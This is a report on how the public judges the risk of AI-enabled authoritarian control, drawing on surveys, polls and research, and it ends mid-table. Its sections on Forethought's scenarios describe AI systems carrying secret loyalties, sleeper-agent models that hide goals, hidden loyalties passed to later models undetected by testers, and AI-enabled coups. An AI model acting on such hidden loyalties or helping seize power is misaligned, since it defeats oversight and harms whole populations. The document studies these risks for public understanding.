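# How the public judges the risk of AI-enabled authoritarian control, and why many find it implausible

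## What is AI-enabled authoritarian control, and what does it mean to find it implausible?

AI-enabled authoritarian control means that a government or a small group uses artificial intelligence to watch, manipulate or coerce a population and to escape accountability to it. This can include facial recognition cameras, automated censorship or propaganda, and coercion ranging from fines to armed force. It differs from ordinary policing because courts, voters and journalists can no longer check the people in charge or remove them.

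Governments used technology for authoritarian control long before AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites Nazi Germany's use of IBM equipment to organise genocide and the Chinese government's censorship of the internet. The paper treats authoritarianism as a set of practices as well as a type of regime, so a democracy can contain some of it. It compares six AI systems in use in countries including the United States and China, among them licence-plate cameras from the American company Flock Safety and a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam. Both democracies and autocracies had features that help authoritarian practices, such as gaps in regulation and the pooling of administrative data for police use. With only six hand-picked systems, the study cannot show how common these features are, and it had to rely on public documents about secretive projects. It does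 show that the issue already concerns democracies as well as dictatorships.

### The four forms

How believable the risk sounds depends heavily on which version a person has in mind. AI could strengthen an existing autocracy, gradually erode a democracy, help a small group seize power, or make authoritarian rule very hard to end.

AI already strengthens some autocracies. In Xinjiang, in western China, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from cameras, WiFi and police checkpoints and flags people whose behaviour fits a pattern it classes as risky, according to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues). The aim is to act before these people have done anything. In Moscow, Metro passengers can pay by face recognition through a system called Sfera. Police have used it to identify people who had joined earlier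 anti-government protests and arrest them before the next one, according to an account of the six-system study in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026).

Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when those in office weaken elections, courts, media and other checks on their power step by step. Hungary took a small step of this kind in March 2025, when its parliament banned the Budapest Pride march, threatened anyone who defied the ban with a fine of 200,000 forint (about €500) and allowed the use of facial recognition to identify them (Euronews, 2025). The changes also allowed facial recognition in all other petty-offence proceedings (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025).

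A parliamentary majority wrote the law, so AI did not cause any of this. The software offered a way to fine individuals in a large crowd. Checks on the government also remained. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) records widespread protests and the Budapest mayor's vow to resist, and the member of the European Parliament who monitors the EU's AI Act told Euronews that the plan violated the act. AI-assisted erosion therefore exists in the sense that governments have taken such steps, but nobody has yet shown that AI caused a democracy to fall.

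In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI systems in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need. No one has staged one. The fullest description is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, which includes an invented case in which a company automates its own research and then its factories. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robot workforce to build a fleet of tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and declares himself head of state.

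Rule that becomes very hard to end is also hypothetical, at least in its extreme form, stable totalitarianism. This is total political control that lasts for a very long time because the usual ways of ending it no longer work. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists those ways as defeat from abroad, resistance at home and the death or departure of the leader. They have worked so far. The Nazis held Germany for 12 years, and Soviet rule in Russia lasted from 1917 to 1991. In the profile's scenario, a dictator gives an AI system control of the army and the surveillance network, with error-correcting software to keep its goals constant, and the system keeps enforcing his wishes after he dies.

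One form can lead to another. A president who erodes a democracy may eventually dissolve the legislature, and a group that takes power with AI could use the same AI to keep it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

One mechanism links all four forms. It starts from rulers' dependence on other people to serve as soldiers and officials, and to work and pay tax. In an essay that Magee quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that present-day autocracies are limited in their repression by "the need to have humans carry out their orders".

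People who are given orders can refuse them, leak the plan, work slowly, or change sides. According to Forethought, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The expectation matters as much as the loyalty, because an officer who doubts that anyone will follow him has a good reason not to attempt a coup.

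AI can take over part of the work of authoritarian control, which also removes people who might have refused to do it. This has gone furthest in surveillance, which used to require a great many people. Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic fall in the money and labour it takes. AI could also take over enforcement. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and Forethought points out that cheap AI labour would let a leader do so, perhaps only against opponents.

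The same process could weaken people outside the state. A general strike hurts a government because the economy stops. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if most production and fighting went on without human beings. Citizens could also lose the influence they have as taxpayers. Forethought compares the situation to the "resource curse" in countries rich in oil or minerals, whose governments live off the resource instead of taxing citizens and tend to become less answerable to them. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies might also become less answerable to its citizens.

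None of this requires AI to replace everybody. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside, so a partly automated army might be enough. But partial automation also leaves many people in place who can still refuse to cooperate, including the engineers who maintain the machines.

Replacing people with AI eliminates refusal only if the AI obeys. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how its AI model Claude should behave. According to the blogger Belshaw, under it Claude should act like a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, and should resist helping anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. A government determined to remove such a rule might succeed. Whether AI would refuse therefore depends on what developers build and who can change it afterwards.

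### Forethought's three risk factors

Forethought's report on the seizure of power explains in detail how the need for human supporters could disappear. It names three risk factors, two of which concern "loyalty", used here to mean whose instructions a system follows when instructions conflict.

AI systems could be openly loyal to the leader of an institution. Suppose a president, as commander-in-chief, insists that military robots obey him, and a tense rivalry with another country speeds up the purchase. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first, a question that lawyers also find hard to resolve. If he then gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out, even though there was no conspiracy.

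A stranger possibility is a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the public but furthers one person's interests. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company who has replaced staff with obedient AI. He could tell those systems to plant a hidden loyalty in the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. An army might eventually test those models, find nothing wrong, and let them run its weapons. There is some evidence that hidden loyalties are possible, because researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought concedes that such deception was crude and easy to discover at the time it was writing.

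Exclusive access means that a few people have AI far better than anyone else's at things like hacking, weapons design or political strategy. If everyone had the same tools, rival groups could hold one another in check. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of companies developing the most advanced AI. It also expects fewer people inside each company to have access, because companies will keep the most dangerous abilities secret and AI will replace researchers who now have access.

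The three make one another worse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an official named Dr Nathan Reeves runs a national AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, has them build a hidden loyalty into everything the project makes, and waits while the army adopts the project's drones and tanks. No outside tester is advanced enough to detect the hidden loyalty.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems of that time. It meant AI that outperforms top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The open and secret loyalties also require armies and governments to use such systems widely. A reader who doubts any of these conditions has a reason to doubt that an AI-enabled coup could happen, but the same doubts don't apply to the camera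 surveillance in Xinjiang.

### Worry, probability and disbelief

People use "implausible" to describe several different reactions. Suppose a respondent called Ruth, a schoolteacher in a stable democracy, talks to a pollster about the possibility of an AI-enabled coup in her country within the next 20 years.

| Judgement | What it means | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | How readily the risk comes to mind when nobody suggests it | She talks about AI and job losses, and never mentions coups |
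| Plausibility judgement | A quick sense of whether a story could be true, before or without estimating a probability | "It sounds like a film" |
| Perceived likelihood | How probable she thinks the outcome is | 5% |
| Perceived severity | How bad she thinks it would be if it happened | 10 out of 10 |
| Concern | A rating of worry, which mixes likelihood, severity and personal values | "Very worried" |

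Ruth is being consistent. A 5% chance of a coup is a one in twenty chance of losing every political right she has, perhaps for good. Suppose she scored the coup as a loss of 100 points and a nuisance such as AI-written spam as a loss of 2. Her average loss from the coup would be 5 points (5% of 100), compared with only 2 from spam that was certain to arrive. Few people do this calculation. Ruth may simply worry about a coup because she thinks it would be a great wrong as well as a great harm.

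Four pollsters could each describe her accurately, one reporting that coups are not on her mind, another that she finds them far-fetched, a third that she thinks them very unlikely, and the last that they alarm her. So people can be very concerned about the risk and still find it implausible, and low salience is not evidence that they find it implausible. Only questions about likelihood, or about whether the story could be true at all, directly test whether they do.

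The same split appears among people who study the subject professionally. The 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism gives a rough estimate for the next century or so: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Together these give a probability of about 0.3%. The profile also says the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, or worse, but ranks the problem somewhat below the organisation's highest priorities because it seems less likely than other catastrophes. The estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects people to fight hard against such a terrible outcome. A low estimate can therefore reflect confidence that others will take the danger seriously, rather than a dismissal of it.

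Those who warn about AI-enabled authoritarian control expect disbelief. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the routes to a military coup it describes "may sound far-fetched", and calls overpowering a country through sheer superiority in AI "even more sci-fi". In its other profile, it says that stable totalitarianism may at first seem "vanishingly unlikely". Forethought also acknowledges that a simultaneous hack of many military systems may seem implausible. These remarks are evidence of how the writers expect their readers to react, and those readers are not a sample of the public. Such doubt is not necessarily mistaken. 80,000 Hours itself accepts that power might stay widely shared, and there are arguments that AI control has built-in limits.

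The claim that people find AI-enabled authoritarian control implausible may well be true of some forms and false of others. The disclaimers all concern the seizure of power and permanent rule, the two forms that nobody has seen. Descriptions of Sfera need no such disclaimer. Some surveys place government control through AI among the public's leading worries about the technology, but a respondent who chooses that answer could be thinking of street cameras or of a coup carried out with drones. Unless the question specifies which, the answer cannot show whether people believe a coup is plausible.

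## How worried are people, and how bad do they think it would be?

When researchers give Americans a list of worries about AI, authoritarian control comes near the top. The most detailed evidence is a study by the website Clearer Thinking, described in Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* In October 2025 the researchers showed 403 people in the United States 16 common worries, one at a time and in random order. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). For each worry, 200 randomly chosen participants read a one-sentence definition, and the other 203 also read a longer description with examples.

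Authoritarian control came third. The study shows its averages in a bar chart. A reader gives figures for the top five in a comment on *What concerns people about AI*, a post about the study on the discussion site LessWrong.

| Rank | Worry | Average rating (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | 3.20 |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | 3.11 |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 3.05 |
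| 4 | Loss of jobs | 2.80 |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 2.74 |

On this scale a 3 means "moderately concerned", so third place reflects moderate worry more than alarm. The top three scored clearly above the bottom twelve, and only job losses, in fourth place, came close enough for the margins of error to overlap. The order within the top three is less certain, and a second sample might well put authoritarian control above scams.

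Participants read a definition about regimes or "powerful entities" that use AI for "pervasive surveillance, manipulation, and suppression of freedoms". The longer description covered street cameras that recognise faces, an arrest at a stadium in China, and software that searches private messages for dissent. An existing autocracy might do these things to become stronger. Neither text mentions a coup or a regime that nobody can ever remove.

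A takeover by a small group is closer to the item on concentration of power, which the researchers defined as a few individuals, companies or governments gaining "disproportionate control over society" by monopolising advanced AI. That item scored 0.31 points lower. The superintelligence item, which came 13th, had a long description that included the possibility that one person in command of a superintelligent AI might control the entire world.

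Worry seems to fall as the scenarios move from cameras to a takeover. The comparison is rough because each item combines several ideas, and much of the superintelligence description is about machines that nobody can control. People might also worry less about concentrated power because they think it would do less harm, rather than because they find it harder to believe.

Each rating partly reflects general unease about AI. Participants who worried a lot about one item tended to worry about the others too (the average correlation was 0.48), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Three-quarters of participants averaged more than 2, or "somewhat concerned", across all items. Someone who rates nearly everything a 3 reveals little about their view of surveillance in particular, so the rank of authoritarian control is more informative than its score.

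Of the listed risks, participants worried least about AI systems suffering. Travis M. suggests that they may have thought this improbable, or may not have cared about the suffering of machines. If the first explanation is right, people worry less about risks that seem far-fetched, and they didn't discount authoritarian control in this way. But the study didn't measure how likely participants thought any of the risks were, so it can't confirm this.

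Political views made little difference to how worried people were. More conservative participants were slightly less worried about inequality and bias, but conservatism had no notable link with any other item, including authoritarian control. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion together explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern. People who said they knew a lot about AI were neither more nor less worried than the rest.

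### Longer descriptions, and worry for oneself

The group that read the longer descriptions was on average 0.14 points more concerned, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference is slightly too strong, because with about 200 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest effect, though a large one looks unlikely. The published figure also combines all the worries, so the description of authoritarian control may have had a larger or smaller effect than the others.

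Travis M. suggests several reasons why the detail had so little effect. Participants may have already made up their minds about AI, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of it, or they may have been so worried at the start that they could not become much more so. Concern may also depend on values as much as on facts. None of this settles whether detail makes the risk more believable, because a reader could finish the stadium story more convinced that such surveillance happens but no more worried about it.

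Participants also rated their general concern about AI before they saw the list and again at the end, so that the researchers could check whether the study itself had worried them. Travis M. does not report whether the ratings changed. Comparing the groups given long and short descriptions can't show whether the study worried people, because both groups had read about all 16 worries by the end.

At the start of the study, participants rated their concern for society about half a point higher, on average, than their concern for their own lives. 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, while 35% did so for their own lives. When each person's two ratings were compared, 43% of participants were more worried for society and 2.4% were more worried for themselves.

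These questions were about AI in general, so the study can't show whether the gap between expected harm to society and expected harm to oneself is as wide for authoritarian control. A person could expect job losses to hurt society but not her own career. An authoritarian government would be harder for an individual to escape, although someone who never goes to protests may still think that surveillance cameras won't affect her.

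The survey's participants came from Positly, Clearer Thinking's own online recruitment platform, and Travis M. mentions no quotas or weighting to make them resemble the US population. People who sign up for online studies may know more about AI than other people do. The ranking also depends on what was on the list, which left out data centres' energy and water use and their effects on nearby communities. The survey covered only one country, a democracy, in the autumn of 2025.

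### The polls of 2026

Larger polls in 2026 mostly asked about AI in broader terms, but one question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked Americans which of two dangers concerned them more. In response, 52% said they were more concerned about human beings using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. This fits the Clearer Thinking results, where the top three worries all involve people using AI against other people.

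The Quinnipiac question doesn't specify which people, though, so respondents could have been thinking of terrorists, fraudsters or the president. The same poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust might make Forethought's scenarios easier to believe, since the head of such a company has a leading role in them. But most people who distrust a chief executive probably don't suspect him of planning a coup.

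The evidence from outside the United States is even vaguer. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. That placed AI ahead of immigration and energy security. The most common fears included job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI, and misuse by "bad actors", and many respondents described AI "taking control".

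Any of these except job losses could include a fear of authoritarian government. So could "malicious use by bad actors", one of the categories that Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) uses to sort Americans' reasons for calling AI unsafe. Labels like this combine worries about one's own government with worries about criminals.

National differences also depend on what the pollster asks. In the Public First survey, the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to society, while Brazil, Nigeria, Vietnam and India were among the most hopeful. But when the Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, Brazil was among the most concerned countries. About half of Brazilian adults said they were more concerned, compared with only 16% of adults in South Korea. A Brazilian could easily expect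 AI to help the country and still dislike the thought of living with it.

### One danger, five very different numbers

The polls that attracted the most attention in September 2026 were about human survival. Politico commissioned one from Public First, which questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% that Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, quotes from Politico. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Politico also polled adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and that more than half in each country saw at least a moderate risk.

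Extinction is a different danger from authoritarian control, and a person can fear one without fearing the other. Polls about extinction are still useful here because many pollsters have asked about it in different ways. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), respondents judged whether the risk was high. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers a survey in which respondents picked the three most likely causes of extinction from a list.

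| Source | Answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Blaze Media, on the Politico poll | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| ABC News | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | AI is one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 9% to 16%, depending on the country |

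The samples and dates differ, but the wording probably explains most of this range. It is easy for a respondent to call herself somewhat concerned, or to call a risk moderate. On YouGov's list, people could compare AI with nuclear war, which between 53% and 65% of them chose. *What does the public think about AI*, a review published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that survey results on this subject depend heavily on how questions are framed, who answers them and when. The same factors can affect polls about authoritarian control.

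### Government surveillance and the Anthropic dispute

Early in 2026, a real dispute over government surveillance confronted Americans. In late February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. The company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans at home. Hegseth's department then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Change Research, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026), and Anthropic sued.

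Several organisations ran polls within weeks of each other. The highest figure for concern comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Rocco reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 76% of Americans in that poll were concerned that AI tools could enable unprecedented government surveillance of citizens.

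Pollsters find similarly high concern about almost any danger of AI they name. In Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), 86% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job losses and 81% about bias. Surveillance is therefore among the public's big worries about AI, but these polls don't show that people worry about it more than the others.

Fewer people agreed when questions were worded more firmly. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). That is still a majority, but it is 22 points below the share who told the other pollster they were concerned.

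Voters were more opposed to the government forcing AI companies to give it access for analysing personal data than for military operations. In a poll of 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March, the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) found that 66% thought the government should not be able to force companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data, while 53% said the same about military operations. Among Republicans, 52% agreed about personal data, even though a Republican government was making the demands. Voters also worry about AI and privacy more generally. In an April Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), 63% of voters said that AI hurts privacy and 13% said that it helps.

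Support shrank again when pollsters asked people to take sides in the dispute itself. In a Morning Consult poll reported by ITIF, 50% of those who had heard of the dispute said penalising Anthropic was government overreach, and 35% thought it necessary for national security. Republicans leaned slightly the other way, by 44% to 39%. Change Research found that nearly half of registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth, and respondents to a survey by EMI Research Solutions (2026) were about evenly divided.

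So more people object to AI surveillance in principle than oppose a particular government that wants fewer limits on it. Party loyalty is one likely reason. Another is that the dispute was also about weapons and whether a private company should be able to dictate terms to an elected government. Someone who dreads surveillance might still think a company shouldn't have that power.

The public also looks to government for protection from AI. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet Americans have little confidence in either political party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most to make decisions about AI, only 22% chose the most popular answer, an independent scientific or ethics board.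 The military and AI companies got 14% each, and a quarter of respondents weren't sure, according to ITIF.

### What people bring up themselves

All these polls described the danger to respondents. Finding out whether people think of it unprompted requires an open question. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed the responses and sorted them into categories. The first question asked how people felt about artificial intelligence.

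The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation that makes it hard to know what is true. Authoritarian control was not among them, even though the survey began only weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. The published summary covers only the most common answers, so some respondents may have mentioned it. Those who cited a lack of regulation may also have partly meant that nobody restrains the state.

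Surveillance did come up in answers to the next question. Slingshot listed six companies, including Anthropic and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and asked, without mentioning surveillance, whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most respondents knew too little to have a view, but privacy and surveillance were among the main themes for those who had one. Palantir was one of the two most criticized companies, while several people praised Anthropic for its position on military and surveillance uses.

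A later question described the dispute using the words "mass surveillance of Americans", and opposition to domestic surveillance was a dominant theme in the answers. That isn't much evidence of what people already had in mind, because the question had just mentioned surveillance. The answers about companies are more informative, and suggest that a fair number of Americans already have this worry and need only a small reminder, such as a company's name, to express it.

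There is a similar gap between belief and priority for extinction. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but did not name it. Voters pick issues they expect politicians to act on, and many will put the cost of living first whatever they believe about AI. This may also explain why authoritarian control doesn't come up in open answers.

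### How bad would it be?

Concern depends on both how bad people think an outcome would be and how likely they think it is, so none of these surveys measures the perceived severity of authoritarian control on its own. To do that, a pollster would have to tell people to assume it had happened and then ask how bad it was. The closest evidence is that 54% called mass surveillance "too dangerous," but they may also have been thinking partly about how likely it was.

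Psychologists have studied judgments of severity more carefully for human extinction, which is relevant here because stable totalitarianism would also be permanent. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked British and American participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most put extinction last. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everybody dead.

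Parfit thought the second difference, between 80% of people dying and everyone dying, was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future, which extinction would prevent. In the basic version of the question, only about a quarter of participants agreed that this difference was the larger one. Most seem to have focused on the immediate deaths, and 80% of the world's population is far more than the remaining 20%.

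Their answers changed when the researchers drew attention to the future. About half chose the step to extinction when asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe. About three-quarters did so when also told that the future would otherwise be far better than the present. People could therefore give weight to a permanent loss, but many did so only when prompted.

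The study covers only catastrophes that kill people, not tyrannies that leave a population alive under a government it can't remove. A researcher could apply the same method to tyranny by asking Ruth, the schoolteacher from the earlier example, to compare continued democracy, a dictatorship that lasts 20 years and one that lasts 1,000. If she reasons as most of Schubert and colleagues' participants did, she will see a huge difference between democracy and the 20-year dictatorship, and a smaller one between the two dictatorships. She would then judge stable totalitarianism to be roughly as bad as an ordinary dictatorship, and would overlook the duration that leads 80,000 Hours to compare it with extinction.

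But she might not reason that way. Extinction leaves nobody behind to suffer, and some people see no great loss in future generations that never exist. Those same people could still be horrified by a thousand-year dictatorship, because it would have victims in every generation. Permanence might therefore count for more for tyranny than for extinction. We can't tell from the extinction experiments whether people reason this way.

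### Who would accept it?

Some people may not see AI-assisted rule as harmful. In a Rasmussen Reports poll for the Heartland Institute, 41% of likely voters under 40 supported giving an advanced AI system authority over public policymaking. Heartland is an American free-market think tank that opposes centralised government power, so it stands to benefit from a figure that makes young voters look careless about their freedom. The proposal was also hypothetical, so respondents could support it without committing to anything.

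It also describes something different from authoritarian control, in which people use AI to govern other people. Many who said yes may have been expressing disgust with politicians and imagining a neutral machine that nobody controlled. But somebody would have to build the system and choose its goals. A voter who wants AI to replace corrupt rulers might be much less keen if the question named the company in charge of it.

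Other surveys found much more resistance to handing decisions to AI. Fortune reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), people were fairly comfortable with AI contributing to decisions as long as it didn't make the final one, and 59% wanted strict regulation. These results don't directly contradict Heartland's figure, which covers only voters under 40, most of whom did not support the idea.

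In China, researchers have asked people about state monitoring that already exists. Kostka's *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019) reports an online survey of 2,209 people about schemes, some commercial and some run by local governments, that rate or blacklist people and businesses for their conduct. About 80% approved and about 1% disapproved. Approval was strongest among older, wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents, whom one might expect to care most about privacy. Kostka argues that they saw the schemes as a source of benefits and a remedy for dishonest dealing.

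There are reasons to be careful with that figure. Some respondents may have hidden their opinions, as people in an autocracy have reason to do even in an anonymous survey. The schemes of that period also relied more on official records and blacklists than on advanced AI. And China's public is unusually positive about AI. Large majorities in China, Indonesia and Thailand see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% of Americans, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026).

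Support for the schemes also depends on what people have heard about them. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao found that Chinese university students supported social credit less after learning that the state could use it for repression. Telling students that it helped maintain social order did not raise support, probably because they had already heard that. Some of the approval in the earlier survey may therefore have come from people who had never heard the case against the system.

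Americans can also become more accepting when they hear about a specific use of AI and what it achieved. When Slingshot Strategies asked about the Anthropic dispute, respondents mostly opposed using AI in war. It then told them that the US military said it had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, half of them in the first 24 hours, and a plurality supported this use. The strongest objectors cited civilian deaths. The question concerned foreign targets, so it can't show how Americans would respond to an equally impressive account of surveillance at home.

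*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a survey experiment on domestic uses of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. When respondents read about gains in efficiency, they trusted the institution more, even though they felt that citizens had less control over it. Other versions of the text explained that people may be unable to understand or challenge an AI's decisions, or to take back the power to decide later. Trust and the sense of control then both fell sharply. A government might therefore win consent for such systems one at a time by emphasizing their efficiency.

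## How likely do people think it is, and do experts agree?

Most of the polls described so far asked people what worried them, but a German study also asked what they expected to happen. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,100 adults short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, ranging from "independently drives automobiles" to "destroys humanity". The sample resembled the German population in age, gender, education and employment. Each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement received about 230 ratings. The results appeared in December 2024, so people answered before Hungary banned the Pride march and before the American dispute over Claude.

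Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, on which six evenly spaced answers are worth −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. The scale had no midpoint, so participants had to lean one way or the other.

These scores are good evidence of which statements people found more likely than others, but they are not probabilities. A score of +60 doesn't mean a 60% chance, because the points on the scale didn't stand for percentages. One person might choose the top point for anything more likely than not, while another might keep it for certainties. An average also doesn't show how divided people were. A score of −20 could mean that everyone leaned slightly towards "will not happen", or that 60% were sure it wouldn't happen and 40% were sure it would.

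### Surveillance seemed likely, and AI politicians did not

The statement "Supervises our private life" averaged +55.6. Only three of the 71 statements scored higher: self-driving cars, misuse by criminals, and AI that learns faster than humans. "Makes political decisions" averaged −17.0. With about 230 ratings each, chance could move either average by roughly 9 points, far too little to explain the 73-point gap between them.

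Participants saw almost the same danger in both, rating the personal risk of a supervised private life at 67.1 and the risk of AI political decisions at 62.8, again on a scale from −100 to +100. They thought AI politicians were unlikely even though they considered the idea dangerous.

Other statements fit the same division. German respondents expected AI to supervise their behaviour in public (+55.2) and control what messages they receive (+51.9), but not to conduct international diplomacy (−25.7) or administer justice (−28.7). They were also doubtful that it would prevent crimes (−5.6), which is odd, since governments usually justify surveillance cameras as a way to prevent crime.

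The study also comes closer to measuring severity than the polls on concern do. Participants rated how positive or negative each development would be for them if it came true. A supervised private life scored −50.6 and political decisions made by AI scored −50.2. People seem to have thought the two about equally bad, but one of them far more likely.

But these ratings are a weak measure of severity. AI that destroys humanity scored −43.4, no worse than AI that watches people at home, and few people would keep that view after thinking about it. Respondents didn't have to compare the statements directly, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured quick reactions to brief phrases rather than careful assessments. The likelihood ratings have the same limitation and are closer to plausibility judgements than to forecasts.

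Across all 71 statements, people's judgments of how likely something was were almost unrelated to how good or bad they thought it would be (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences in overall evaluation.

That result counts against two simple theories about disbelief. If people generally pushed unpleasant futures out of their minds, they would have rated the worst statements least likely, and if dread made a future seem more probable, they would have rated those statements most likely. Neither pattern appeared overall, though both tendencies may exist and cancel each other out, and a correlation across such a mixed list can't rule out wishful thinking about any one statement. Still, we can't infer from people's strong dislike of a future that they think it unlikely, or the reverse.

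Neither age nor gender had a notable link with how likely people thought the statements were, though older participants saw more risk in AI. People who described themselves as open to new experiences, or who felt better prepared to use AI, expected slightly more of the statements to come true.

### Who is doing the watching?

None of these statements quite describes AI-enabled authoritarian control, because AI is the subject of each one and most leave out the people who use it. A participant who expected AI to supervise private life could have been thinking of a government, an employer or a company that sells advertising. The high score shows that people find constant monitoring realistic, but not whether they expect a government to use it to escape accountability.

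The political statement is even further from the subject because, like the Heartland poll's question about AI policymaking, it describes AI itself governing. A president who used AI to find and arrest his critics would still be making the political decisions himself. So a German who rated that statement "will not happen" has expressed doubt that AI will govern, but may or may not doubt that a leader will use AI to control people.

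"Is influenced by an elite" comes nearest to control by a small group, and people leaned towards expecting it (+27.8). But the phrase is mild, and someone could agree with it just because a few companies already build the most advanced models.

Answers to another question are a further hint that participants were thinking more about machines than about rulers. When asked to choose the main aim of AI governance, 45.3% picked human control and supervision, while 4.5% picked accountability. Human control is a good safeguard against a machine that nobody commands, but accountability matters more when the danger is a government that already has firm control of the machine. Participants could choose only one aim, so many who didn't pick accountability may still value it.

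Expectations were also weaker when the wording was more personal. People expected AI to supervise "our private life" but tended not to expect that it "threatens my private future" (−15.8). The second phrase also adds the idea of harm, and a person can expect cameras to watch her without expecting this to hurt her. Americans in the Clearer Thinking study were similarly more worried for society than for themselves.

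### What AI researchers expected

The same team put the 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers with those of the German public. The study appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. These are the average expectations for the statements most relevant to political control, with a few others for comparison.

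| "In 10 years, AI …" | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +90.5 |
| supervises our private life | +55.6 | +61.1 |
| supervises our behavior in public | +55.2 | +70.8 |
| controls what messages we receive | +51.9 | +65.0 |
| is influenced by an elite | +27.8 | +52.2 |
| determines warfare | +23.8 | +39.8 |
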